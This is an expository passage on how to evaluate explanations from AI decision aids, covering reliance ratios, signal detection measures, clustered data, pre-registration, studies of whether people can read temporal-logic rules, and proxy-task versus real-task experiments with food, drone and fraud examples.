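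Confidence calibration compares how sure people are with how often they are right. After each track, the battle manager states the probability that the label is correct. If she is well calibrated, about eight in ten of the labels she rates at 80 per cent will be right. A common summary is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right label counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. However, she can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell right labels from wrong ones, for example if the tool is right three times in four and she answers "75 per cent" every time.

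Situation awareness means knowing what is going on around you, what it implies and what is likely to happen next. The engineer Mica Endsley developed a method for measuring it in the 1980s. Researchers freeze the simulation at unannounced moments, blank the screens and ask questions, such as where the nearest friendly aircraft is, which labels are based on radar alone, or what the tool will do if a particular track turns south. They then compare the answers with the simulator's record. This can reveal a misunderstanding before it causes a mistake. It also tests memory, and an operator who knows where to look on the screen may not remember the answer. Researchers can instead leave the screens on and time her answers, but this gives her one more thing to do.

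A workload scale shows how demanding an explanation is to use. On the best-known scale, NASA's Task Load Index, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. An explanation that improves decisions in a quiet session but exhausts the operator may do harm in a busy one. Low workload is hard to interpret, since the explanation may be clear or the operator may have stopped checking. Timing the operator's responses to a side task, such as acknowledging radio calls, helps because this measure doesn't depend on the operator's own account.

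Self-reports are easy to collect, but people's ratings can change independently of what they can do. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed a six-item questionnaire on how well people feel they can predict a system, and tested it with 200 people using a program that classifies the sentiment of a text. Adding explanations changed how predictable the program felt, but not how accurately participants predicted it. Making the program more random worsened their predictions, but didn't change how predictable it felt.

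How predictable people found the system in that study was still related to how well they predicted it, whereas people who trusted it more tended to predict it less well. A careful question about one specific thing may therefore be more useful than a general question about trust. Schuff and colleagues recommend measuring feeling and performance together, because a gap between them is informative. People's reports of their own behaviour also have limits. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between how much participants said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice was 0.425, so their answers accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation. Researchers should ask the same questions in every condition. In an earlier version of the fraud experiment, researchers asked analysts about usefulness only after showing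 them explanations, so there was nothing to compare the answers with.

### The two reliance ratios

Many experiments record how often people go along with the system. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines two such measures, neither of which accounts for whether the system was right. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the system's output. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the system's answer.

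To find out, researchers use a two-step procedure, which Raees and Papangelis found in 20 of their 22 experiments. The operator decides alone, sees the output and decides again. Her own answer, the output and her final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. In four of them, her own answer and the output are both right or both wrong, and it is hard to say whether she relied on the tool or on herself. Two ratios use only the other four. In the definitions that *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces, they are:

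Relative AI reliance = cases where she was wrong, the tool was right and she switched to the right answer ÷ all cases where she was wrong and the tool was right

Relative self-reliance = cases where she was right, the tool was wrong and she kept her answer ÷ all cases where she was right and the tool was wrong

The rate at which people switch to correct advice and the rate at which they keep a correct answer of their own should both be high, and a study that reports only one can mislead. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples made people more likely to switch to correct advice than explanations listing influential inputs did, but less likely to keep a correct answer of their own than people who saw no explanation.

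The drone experiment by Nguyen and colleagues had a similar result. It compared a group without explanations, a group with a dashboard of explanations and a group that could question a chatbot about each alert. Accuracy rose from 0.62 without explanations to 0.74 with the dashboard and 0.71 with the chatbot. The rate of switching to correct advice rose from 0.35 to 0.50 with the dashboard and 0.48 with the chatbot. But participants who had been right when the tool was wrong kept their answer 57 per cent of the time without explanations, 29 per cent with the dashboard and 11 per cent with the chatbot. Anyone who looked only at accuracy would have recommended the explanations, although they made people much worse at rejecting the tool's wrong advice, which is the part of the job that only a person can do.

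These ratios are often calculated from very few cases. Each participant in the drone experiment saw six wrong alerts, and only those she had first judged correctly could count towards her self-reliance. If she judged none of them correctly at first, the ratio is undefined. The two-step procedure also differs from the real job, where a battle manager usually sees the track and its label at the same moment. Having to commit herself first may make her more independent than she would be at work. Researchers can check this by showing some operators the label from the start and using the condition without AI to estimate what they would have decided alone.

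### A worked example: 40 labels, 10 of them wrong

A battle manager judges 40 tracks with labels only, and later judges another 40 of similar difficulty with labels and explanations. In each set, 30 labels are right and 10 are wrong.

| | Labels only | Labels with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted (of 30) | 26 | 29 |
| Wrong labels accepted (of 10) | 4 | 7 |
| Correct decisions (of 40) | 32 (80%) | 32 (80%) |
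| Errors caught (of 10) | 6 | 3 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.36 | 1.31 |
| Threshold, c | −0.43 | −1.18 |

Her accuracy is the same with and without explanations, but she catches half as many errors with them. Either the explanations made her worse at telling right labels from wrong ones, or they made her more willing to accept any label. Signal detection theory can distinguish between these effects.

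The theory assumes that the operator finds some labels more convincing than others. Right labels are more convincing on average, and the theory represents how convincing right and wrong labels are as two overlapping bell curves of equal width. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", as the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, she cannot tell right labels from wrong ones. The threshold, c, is how convincing a label must be before she accepts it, measured from the midpoint between the curves. In the convention of *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a negative c means that she tends to accept labels, and a positive c means that she tends to reject them.

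Let H be the share of right labels she accepts and F the share of wrong labels she accepts. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

With labels only, H is 26/30, or 0.867, and F is 4/10, or 0.4. Their z values are 1.11 and −0.25, so d′ = 1.11 + 0.25 = 1.36 and c = −½ × (1.11 − 0.25) = −0.43. With explanations, H is 0.967 and F is 0.7, with z values of 1.83 and 0.52, so d′ = 1.31 and c = −1.18. Her ability to tell right labels from wrong ones has barely changed, but she has become much more willing to accept both.

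This large shift did not change her accuracy. When one label in four is wrong and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, her best threshold is about −0.8. She was too cautious with labels only, and too accepting by almost the same amount with explanations. With explanations, she rejected three fewer correct labels and accepted three more wrong ones.

Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If accepting a wrong label does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, her best threshold is about +0.9, and the explanations have moved her further from it. *Beyond AI advice* points out, however, that leaning towards an AI's advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person. A real study of this tool would also count wrong "hostile" and wrong "not hostile" labels separately, because a wrong "hostile" label endangers a friendly aircraft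 and a wrong "not hostile" label endangers the people on the ground.

The reliance ratios also require her initial judgements. Suppose that in each set she was initially wrong about 9 of the 30 correctly labelled tracks and right about 8 of the 10 mislabelled ones, and that she never changed an answer that the label confirmed. With labels only, she switched to the right answer in 5 of the 9 cases and kept her own in 6 of the 8, for ratios of 0.56 and 0.75. With explanations, she switched in 8 of the 9 but kept her own answer in only 3 of the 8, for ratios of 0.89 and 0.38. The first ratio rises and the second falls, which fits with a change in her willingness to accept labels. If the explanations had helped her tell good labels from bad, both ratios could have risen.

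Experiments do find this pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but their effect on whether people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper therefore warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues more generally that evaluations based on accuracy and agreement cannot show whether a design has moved the user's threshold.

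The formulas don't work if she accepts every right label or no wrong ones, because z is infinite at 0 and 1. A common remedy, used in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), is to add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. Here that gives a d′ of 1.29 without explanations and 1.19 with them, so the conclusion is the same.

One person's results are also very imprecise. With only ten wrong labels, each value of d′ has a standard error of about 0.5 or 0.6. Her true sensitivity with labels only could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.3, so although her scores barely changed, her ability may have changed more. The study needs many more decisions, most of them from other people.

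### Why repeated decisions count for less

Suppose 12 battle managers judge 40 tracks each. Their 480 decisions contain less information than 480 decisions by different people, because an operator who is cautious about one track tends to be cautious about the others. After seeing her first 20 decisions, a researcher learns less from her next 20 than from 20 by someone new.

The intraclass correlation measures this similarity. It is the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between people. It is 0 if one person's decisions are no more alike than those of different people, and 1 if all of a person's decisions turn out the same. The design effect converts it into the factor by which a simple count exaggerates the sample. If each person makes m decisions and the correlation is ρ:

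design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If each operator makes 40 decisions and the correlation between decisions by the same operator is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9. The 480 decisions are then equivalent to about 98 independent ones (480 / 4.9). If the group's accuracy is 80 per cent, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. Treating all 480 decisions as independent would give a margin of less than 4 points.

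Longer sessions hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 12 ÷ 0.1, or 120, however many tracks the 12 operators judge. Recruiting 24 operators for 20 tracks each would keep the total at 480 decisions but raise the effective number to about 166. This is awkward for operator studies because it is usually much easier to get another hour with the same person than to recruit another person.

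In the drone experiment, Nguyen and colleagues may have treated several scores from each person as independent. This would inflate their test statistic, which grows with the difference between groups and with the number of independent scores. For 57 people with the reported averages and spreads, a rough calculation gives a statistic of about 10 for self-reliance (keeping a correct judgement) and between 1 and 2 for switching to correct advice. The paper reports 38 and 11. With the smaller figures, the fall in self-reliance would still be hard to attribute to chance, but the rise in switching to correct advice could easily be luck.

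The calculation of 98 applies when researchers estimate an average or compare separate groups of operators. When every operator works in every condition, differences in general skill and caution largely cancel out, and what matters is how much the explanation's effect varies from person to person. This is the design's main advantage for small groups. With only three analysts, Amarasinghe and colleagues could not randomly assign analysts to conditions, so they randomly assigned payments instead. They also ran analyses that allowed for differences between the analysts. The three analysts were the merchant's entire review team, so the results describe that team well but are weaker evidence about analysts elsewhere.

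If 12 battle managers all see the same ten wrong labels, they have 120 chances to catch an error but only ten different errors. One unusually easy error can change every operator's result. Researchers can prepare a larger pool of errors and give each operator a different selection, then fit a statistical model that allows for differences between cases as well as between operators.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

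A study with many measures can produce a false positive by chance. If an explanation has no effect and researchers test ten independent measures, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40 per cent. A developer could then publish the measure that appeared to improve and leave out the rest.

Researchers write the analysis plan before collecting any data and lodge a dated copy somewhere public, or with an independent office if the work is secret. The plan specifies one main measure and one main comparison, for example errors caught with the explanation against errors caught with the output only. It also gives the pass mark, the number of operators and the reasons for excluding anyone. It states how to score a track on which the operator ran out of time or passed the decision to someone else, because these choices can change the result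 and are tempting to make afterwards. If some mistakes are worse than others, the plan sets their weights. Amarasinghe and colleagues did this weighting by giving each wrong decision a dollar value. They settled some of those values after the experiment, partly by consulting the analysts, but setting them beforehand would have been safer.

Running the whole analysis on invented data first is a good way to find out whether the study can answer its question, especially when the explanation may make no difference. With two groups of six battle managers, 40 tracks each and the correlation of 0.1, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy is about 16 percentage points. If such a study found no difference, the explanation could still be raising or lowering accuracy by 10 points. The plan should therefore state the smallest effect that would matter to the air force, and the researchers should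 claim that an explanation makes no practical difference only if their results exclude effects of that size.

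## Are rules written in a readable form read correctly?

A developer could skip expensive operator studies if some ways of writing down a system's behaviour were readable to anyone. Researchers assume roughly this when they call a list of rules, a decision tree or a logical formula interpretable without testing whether people read it correctly. A fairly simple test is to give people rules in one of these forms, ask what a system following them could do, and mark the answers.

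### Signal temporal logic

Logical formulas make a good test because their meaning is exact. Signal temporal logic, or STL, is a notation for rules about quantities that change over time, such as a robot's position or speed. As *Video2STL* (2026) sets out, a formula combines simple conditions on those quantities using "and", "or" and "not", and adds operators for time. G means "always" and F means "eventually", each within a stated interval. Suppose a robot moves around a grid, and x and y are its column and row. A short rule might be:

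F[0,30] (x = 8 and y = 3)

In words, at some point in the first 30 steps the robot stands on the square in column 8, row 3.

Now suppose a flag stands on that square, and the robot wins if it brings the flag home without hitting a motionless opponent in column 5. The robot could obey the rule and still lose, either by hitting the opponent or by reaching the flag and never coming home. A second rule, G[0,30] (x < 6), would keep the robot in the first five columns for all 30 steps, so no route could satisfy both rules. Each rule is easy to read by itself, but the reader also has to work out everything the rules allow together.

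Published formulas are often harder. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) quotes one from earlier work about three quantities, z, y and v, that can be satisfied in two ways. In the first, z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491 and v stays at 3.31 or more from 473 to 490. In the second, z does not stay below 1.69 and y falls below 10.54 at some time between 473 and 491. A reader has to notice that z does not "stay below" 1.69 if it reaches that value for even a single moment.

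The team also examined the evidence for claims that such formulas are readable. They searched the Web of Science database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic and "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparency". Of the 38 results, 25 claimed that people could interpret the formulas. Three of the 25 cited social science research in support, and none had tested whether anyone other than the authors could interpret the formulas. One search in one database will have missed some papers. But the team checked whether each paper included such an experiment, so the result is less sensitive to the wording of abstracts than Suh and colleagues' count of 18,254 papers.

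### The capture-the-flag experiment

Siu and his co-authors then ran the experiment themselves with 62 adults. They recruited some from a pool of public volunteers and others by emailing research groups in formal methods, the field that develops these logics. Participants learnt the game and the notation, and answered practice questions with feedback. They earned $5 for finishing and 67 cents for each correct answer, with a $25 bonus for the highest score.

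Each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. Each case showed a starting position and a set of rules for the blue team, and the participant chose one of three answers: the rules guarantee that blue wins, no plan can satisfy the rules, or the rules allow plans in which blue loses. The rules appeared as a raw formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. They had between 17 and 49 symbols, which Siu told MIT News was "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

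On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would score 33 per cent. But half of the 60 cases were valid, so answering "valid" every time would score about 50 per cent, slightly more than the average participant scored. Participants may have been somewhat better at telling good rules from faulty ones than the average suggests, because someone who saw that the rules were faulty but chose the wrong fault apparently got no credit.

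The format made no detectable difference to accuracy, although participants tended to prefer the English version when asked afterwards. That version had no unfamiliar symbols, so the result weakens the argument that people made mistakes only because the symbols were unfamiliar. Longer and more deeply nested rules did not lead to clearly worse answers, but all the rules were fairly simple.

Participants were also biased towards approval. They answered correctly more often than not when the rules were valid, but were wrong more often than right when the rules allowed blue to lose, and the effect was large. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan, although rules are valid only if every plan they permit wins. In a safety check, approving faulty rules is more dangerous than rejecting good ones, because it lets the fault into use rather than causing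 a delay.

Participants were more confident when they were right, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation, so their confidence was almost no help in spotting these mistakes. The 13 who were familiar with formal methods were very confident throughout, with no measurable difference in confidence between their right and wrong answers. Greater familiarity was only weakly associated with higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.28).

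### Earlier tests with trained readers

Earlier experiments tested people with some relevant training and had more mixed results. Siu and colleagues describe work from the 1990s by Vinter and others on Z, another specification language. Computer scientists trained in Z sometimes read its formulas as if they were everyday speech, and years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. In a later study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, students on a specification course evidently found it easier to recognise the notation than to work out what followed from it. They interpreted Z symbols correctly 89 per cent of the time, logical implications 79 per cent and incomplete operations 63 per cent.

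The most encouraging results come from Zimmerman, Lundqvist and Leveson, in *Investigating the Readability of State-Based Formal Requirements Specification Languages*. They gave 12 graduate students, half in computer science and half in aeronautics, specifications of real aerospace systems in several equivalent notations. One specification described when an aircraft's flight management system should switch between speed modes during a climb. The students had to find a particular condition, predict what the system would do in a given situation, or edit the rules. The students generally did very well on these rules, whichever notation they used. Nine of the 12 found tables the most readable, and seven ranked logical formulas last.

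But the students sometimes made mistakes with the specifications they found readable. All 12 said specifications were easier to read when a system's states were grouped into larger ones, as a traffic light's green, yellow and red might all belong to "on". Half misread the grouped version without realising it, and made no such errors with the ungrouped one. Seven preferred a version in which parts of the system triggered one another through internal signals, yet 11 of the 12 failed to edit it correctly. Zimmerman and his co-authors call the study preliminary, and 12 people are too few to rank the notations with any certainty.

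The questions probably explain part of the gap between these scores and the 45 per cent. The aerospace students mostly had to say what the rules implied for one situation, while the capture-the-flag players had to consider every plan that the rules allowed. Greenman and others asked people who knew linear temporal logic, a related notation, whether one given sequence of events obeyed a formula, and these participants also scored higher than the capture-the-flag players. But when Siu and colleagues reanalysed those answers, they found the same weakness. Right answers clearly outnumbered wrong ones except in some cases where the sequence violated the formula.

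Operators may face either kind of question. During a mission, a battle manager may want to know how a drone will respond to one aircraft. Beforehand, she may have to decide whether its rules are safe for the whole patrol. A model checker can search through possible plans more reliably than a person, and in the game it could answer the second question because "winning" has an exact definition. But it needs the operator's goal as a formula, and goals such as "watch out for nearby cyclists" are hard to write down completely, so somebody still has to compare the rules with what people want. The Patriot criteria behind the Tornado shooting did not fully capture what people wanted.

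### Does practice with examples help?

In a follow-up, also called *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether people judge rules better if they first explore what the rules allow. The participants were 55 adults, again mostly from the general public. Each saw ten maps, each with a set of rules, and decided whether the rules guaranteed a win or could lead to a loss. The rules used the words "always" and "eventually" in place of symbols.

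A control group only had to answer "valid" or "invalid". The other two groups used active learning, which means doing something with the material instead of only reading it. They had to draw three winning routes that obeyed the rules before answering "valid", or one losing route that obeyed them before answering "invalid". A program checked each route one of these groups drew and refused any that broke the rules, while the other group had no such feedback.

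Accuracy averaged 62 per cent in the control group, 66 per cent with active learning alone, 67 per cent with active learning and feedback, and 65 per cent overall. Each group did better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The differences between groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.453), which means that chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 45 per cent of the time.

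The reported statistics contain an error. The paper gives F, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, as 0.0804. That would correspond to a p value of about 0.92. An F of 0.804 would give about 0.45, close to the reported p value, so the most likely explanation is a stray zero. Hurley and colleagues' preprint contains the same mismatched pair. Neither value of F suggests a difference between the groups.

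However, the experiment was too small to rule out a useful gain. After the researchers excluded people who had given up, each group had about 15 people. A rough calculation from the reported averages and spreads puts the effect of active learning with feedback between 6 points worse and 16 points better than the control. The experiment also lasted only one session, while the strongest evidence for active learning comes from courses that run for a semester or more.

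The rise from 45 to 65 per cent does not show that people read these rules better than those in the first experiment, because the second offered two possible answers instead of three, which raised the score expected from guessing from 33 to 50 per cent. The improvement over guessing was about 18 per cent of the maximum possible in the first experiment and 30 per cent in the second. Excluding the eight people who gave up, whom the researchers identified only afterwards, probably also raised the second figure. Participants were not significantly worse on faulty rules than on valid ones, so the bias towards approval did not clearly reappear, and the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for low accuracy.

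Drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent, from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40, but helped little. The routes they drew suggest why. In the group without feedback, about a third of the routes broke the rules. But when the rules were faulty, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed them. Finding three safe routes does not show that a fourth is safe, and searching for safe routes may have drawn attention away from the dangerous one. One participant took a better approach and imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught.

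Hurley and her co-authors suggest training people to search for failures in this way, or having software find borderline cases for them. STL suits the second idea because a program can calculate by how much a route satisfies or breaks a formula. A score just above zero means the route barely complies. *SPECOLA* (2026) describes a tool that calculates such scores for simulated robots, partly to help researchers choose which of several hundred runs to watch. Operators might find it easier to judge a few barely permitted routes than the formula that permits them, but this would also need testing.

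### Does a more correct explanation help?

The STL experiments used rules that described the robot's permitted behaviour exactly. Explanations of machine-learning models are usually approximations, so developers calculate how closely an explanation matches the model and treat a higher score as better for users. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption with 200 online participants. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

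In a forward simulation task, participants predicted how an AI would label line graphs. The researchers simulated the AI, so they knew exactly what determined each label. A peak at one place in the graph meant Class A, and a valley there meant Class B. Random ups and downs of similar size hid this feature, and a coloured highlight showed where to look. For one group, the highlight was centred on the right place. For the other groups, the researchers shifted it so that only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of it covered the feature. Everyone practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then took a test on 20 graphs without feedback.

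| Share of the highlight on the right place | Average accuracy (guessing = 50%) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

When the highlight was 70 per cent correct, users' accuracy was clearly lower than with a fully correct highlight and little better than guessing. Lowering correctness to 55 per cent made no meaningful difference. The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive, because the results were consistent with anything from no loss to a loss of 15 points. If one developer's explanations score 85 and a rival's score 100, we cannot tell from this experiment whether users would benefit from the higher score.

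Many people could not predict the AI even when they saw a fully correct highlight. Of the 51 participants who saw one, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test graphs right, while many of the others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could name the pattern the AI used. Nine described a wrong pattern and two reported none. Some may have learnt to use the highlight without understanding the rule, although a pattern in an abstract graph is also hard to put into words.

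For this task, a developer could use a computed score to reject poor explanations, but not to establish that people understood the good ones. Real explanation methods may fail in ways other than pointing slightly to one side, and the usual computed measures do not use this scale. Baer and colleagues also chose meaningless graphs so that nobody could draw on outside knowledge, whereas an intensive-care doctor looking at a heart trace might see at once that a highlight had missed the important part.

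### From these participants to operators

None of the participants in the two Lincoln Laboratory experiments took part as an operator of the system under test, so whether their failures matter depends on what a developer has claimed. A claim that formulas are interpretable in themselves covers people in general, so a group of ordinary adults who cannot interpret them is a counterexample, even though they have never sat at a military console.

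A counterexample is convincing only if the participants understood the question and made an effort. In the first experiment, they received instruction, practice and payment for correct answers, and the English format removed the symbols. The result is therefore reasonable evidence against the general claim, but it doesn't show that nobody can read the rules, since individual scores varied widely.

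The developer can narrow the claim to say that trained users can interpret the formulas. Most of the participants then no longer count against it. The 13 who knew formal methods are more relevant, and their results suggest that knowing the logic is not enough. But they were few, and people who write formulas for a living don't necessarily practise checking them by hand. Siu and colleagues decline to extend their results to people who validate real robots, noting that these users might have different training, know from experience how often the rules are faulty, and face worse consequences for a mistake.

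Those differences could help or hurt. A battle manager who knows the airspace might notice that a rule lets a drone cross a corridor used by friendly aircraft, where a member of the public would see only coordinates. She might also see similar rules every week and learn which ones cause trouble. But real rule sets are much longer than a paragraph, and she might have to check them late at night between radio calls. It is unclear from the capture-the-flag scores which effect would be stronger.

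Even if the 62 members of the public had averaged 95 per cent, their scores would not have shown whether trained operators read the rules correctly. They would have supported the general claim of readability, but only for short rules that people read without interruption in a game where half the rule sets were faulty. A battle manager who had approved 200 sound rule sets in a row might still miss the fault in the next one. Stand-in participants can therefore refute a broad claim of readability cheaply, but a claim about trained operators has to be tested with trained operators.

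The experiments with stand-ins can still help plan that test. Because people often approved rules that allowed a loss, an operator study should include many rule sets that work on most routes and fail on a few. Battle managers who rejected a set would have to describe a route on which it failed, so that a lucky guess would not count as understanding.

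## Do simpler tasks, other people and self-reports predict how operators will do?

A researcher who can't get battle managers to a console for a week can give people a simpler task, such as predicting the AI's output. She can also recruit students or online workers instead, or ask participants how well they understood the tool rather than counting their mistakes.

A substitute for an operator study needs to identify the better design, even if its scores differ from the operators'. If online workers catch 40 per cent of errors with one kind of explanation and 60 per cent with another, while battle managers catch 70 and 85 per cent, the workers' results still identify the better explanation. The substitute fails if it favours the worse design or misses a difference that matters. The most useful evidence comes from experiments that change only the task, the people or the measure. Few such experiments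 exist, and most are several years old.

### Predicting the AI or making the decision

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared a proxy task with a real decision. They used photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on the plate. The AI was right 75 per cent of the time. Its explanations either showed four photographs of plates that it treated as similar or listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Either kind could reveal a mistake, as when the ingredient list included avocados and bacon but the plate held apples and beets.

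In the first experiment, 183 online workers did forward simulation, which meant seeing each plate, its true fat content and an explanation, then predicting what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 workers judged the fat content themselves: 65 saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, 19 saw the recommendation alone and 18 had no AI. Everyone judged 24 plates, and people who saw explanations had 12 plates with each kind of explanation.

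| | Example photographs | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Would prefer to use this AI | 62% | 38% |
| **Making the decision** | | |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |

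People predicted the AI equally well with both kinds of explanation. But when they had to make the decision, they rejected its wrong recommendations 15 percentage points more often if they had the example photographs. A developer who ran only the proxy task of predicting the AI would have missed this difference.

Buçinca and her co-authors think the reason is effort. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but they can judge a plate by accepting the AI's recommendation. Participants in the proxy task found the ingredient lists slightly more demanding, so people making the real decision may have skipped them and trusted the AI. In a third study, 11 people made the real decision while thinking aloud. Eight of them preferred the photographs, as most people in the proxy task had. Talking through each decision may have made them study the explanations more closely, though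 11 people are too few to be sure.

If that is right, forward simulation measures what people can work out from an explanation when they have to, but not how much they will bother to work out on the job.

The team repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the experiments differed in more than the question participants answered. For instance, people in the proxy task knew the true fat content. Participants without AI also did no better than guessing on the real task, answering a yes-or-no question correctly 46 per cent of the time. The photographs may have helped mainly because people who couldn't judge the fat in a dish could compare it with similar dishes. A dietitian would need that help less. The study shows that a proxy task can miss an important difference, but it compared only one pair of explanations,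 so it can't show how often this happens.

### The same fraud analysts, tested twice

Researchers can also keep the operator's real task but simplify the conditions. Two studies of online payment fraud show how much this can matter, because the same three professional analysts took part in both. In both studies, they reviewed payments to the same merchant, with risk scores from the model the merchant used in its business.

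In the first study, *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), the analysts judged 200 payments from the transaction data alone, 200 with the model's score as well, and 900 with the score and an explanation. Three methods produced 300 explanations each, and each explanation listed the six inputs that had most influenced the score.

Accuracy was 62 per cent with the data alone, 51 per cent with the score, and between 57 and 60 per cent with the explanations. The score seemed to mislead the analysts, and the explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described this gain as statistically significant, but the original paper reports that it was not. A rough calculation combining the three methods puts the gain at about 7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8.

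In the second study, Amarasinghe and colleagues used the real fraud rate of 15 per cent instead of 50 per cent, let analysts escalate payments to a senior colleague, and included the two placebo explanations. Each condition had 500 payments. Accuracy was 77 per cent with the data alone, 82 per cent with the score, and between 81 and 83 per cent with every kind of explanation, including the placebos. By the same rough calculation, the real explanations changed accuracy by 0 points, give or take 4.

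The mix of payments probably explains part of the contrast. When analysts in the first study had only the data, they rejected just a quarter of the payments, although about half were fraudulent. They may have relied on their experience at work, where fraud is rare, and this would have misled them here.

The mix of cases can't easily explain everything, though. Analysts with the model's score caught 25 per cent of the fraud in the first study and 49 per cent in the second, and the share of fraud caught doesn't directly depend on how common fraud is. The researchers changed several conditions at once, and the analysts had more practice by the second study, so it is impossible to say which change mattered most.

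The two estimates of what explanations added are also compatible, because a gain of 2 or 3 points would fit both. The first study gave weak evidence that explanations helped, and a larger, more realistic study did not confirm it. The first study already had professional analysts, real payments and a working model, so using real operators was not enough to make its encouraging result reliable.

The decision times in the second study include a ten-minute penalty for each payment that an analyst escalated, to allow for the senior colleague's work. Analysts escalated 5.9 per cent of payments with the data alone and 2.2 per cent with the score. About 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved per payment therefore came from fewer escalations, and only about 6 from analysts deciding faster. Without the penalty, analysts spent about as long on payments with TreeSHAP explanations as on those with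 random lists. This weakens the suggestion that they had learnt to ignore explanations by the time they saw the random ones.

### Measuring mistakes in money

If 15 per cent of payments are fraudulent, someone who approves every payment is right 85 per cent of the time. That is better than the analysts managed in any condition of the second study, so accuracy is clearly a poor measure of their work. Amarasinghe and colleagues instead used percent dollar regret, which is the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned:

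percent dollar regret = [(β + δλ) × value of honest payments rejected + α × value of fraudulent payments approved] ÷ [(1 + λ) × value of all honest payments]

Here λ is the customer's likely future spending, as a multiple of the current payment. The team set it at 3. When an analyst rejects a legitimate payment, β is the chance of losing that sale (0.5) and δ is the chance of losing the customer permanently (0.1). Rejecting a legitimate payment therefore costs, on average, 0.8 times its value (0.5 + 0.1 × 3).

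The cost of approving a fraudulent payment, α, is 3 times the payment's value. It covers the lost goods, card fees and the risk of attracting more fraud. The paper gives α as −3 because it is a loss, but the formula adds losses, so α must be positive in the calculation.

Suppose two analysts review the same 20 payments of $100, 17 honest and 3 fraudulent. Anna catches all the fraud but rejects two honest payments. Ben approves every honest payment but also two fraudulent ones. Both are right 18 times out of 20, an accuracy of 90 per cent. Perfect decisions would have earned 4 × $1,700, or $6,800.

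- Anna's mistakes cost 0.8 × $200 = $160, so her regret is 2.4 per cent.
- Ben's mistakes cost 3 × $200 = $600, so his regret is 8.8 per cent.

If one of the frauds Ben missed had been worth $600 instead of $100, his regret would have been 31 per cent and his accuracy would have stayed the same.

The analysts' regret in the real study was 9.5 per cent with the data alone and 8.9 per cent with the score. It was between 9.7 and 11.6 per cent with real explanations and 9.0 or 9.7 per cent with meaningless ones. None of these differences was statistically significant. If fraudulent and honest payments were similar in size, approving everything would have led to a regret of about 13 per cent, so the analysts did better than that by this measure. Regret hardly changed with the score because the score had improved accuracy mainly by stopping analysts from rejecting honest payments, which costs less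 than approving fraudulent ones.

The weights are partly guesswork, so the team tried others, including costs for missed fraud from 1 to 6 times the payment. No combination produced a significant difference between conditions. The researchers also assumed that the senior colleague always decided correctly, so an analyst who escalated every payment would have a percent dollar regret of zero. Researchers who use this measure should also report the time or cost of escalation.

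### What participants say about explanations

In the food experiment, 65 per cent of people making the real decision put more trust in the AI with ingredient lists, although they caught more of its errors with photographs. People in the proxy task preferred the photographs, so a developer who followed their preference would have chosen the better design for catching errors. One lucky match is no reason to trust ratings from proxy tasks, but it shows that a realistic task won't necessarily make people's preferences a better guide to their performance.

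Self-reports correctly indicated whether to provide an explanation, but not which kind. People rated the AI as more helpful with explanations than without them (3.78 against 3.26 on a five-point scale), and they were also more accurate with explanations (74 per cent against 68).

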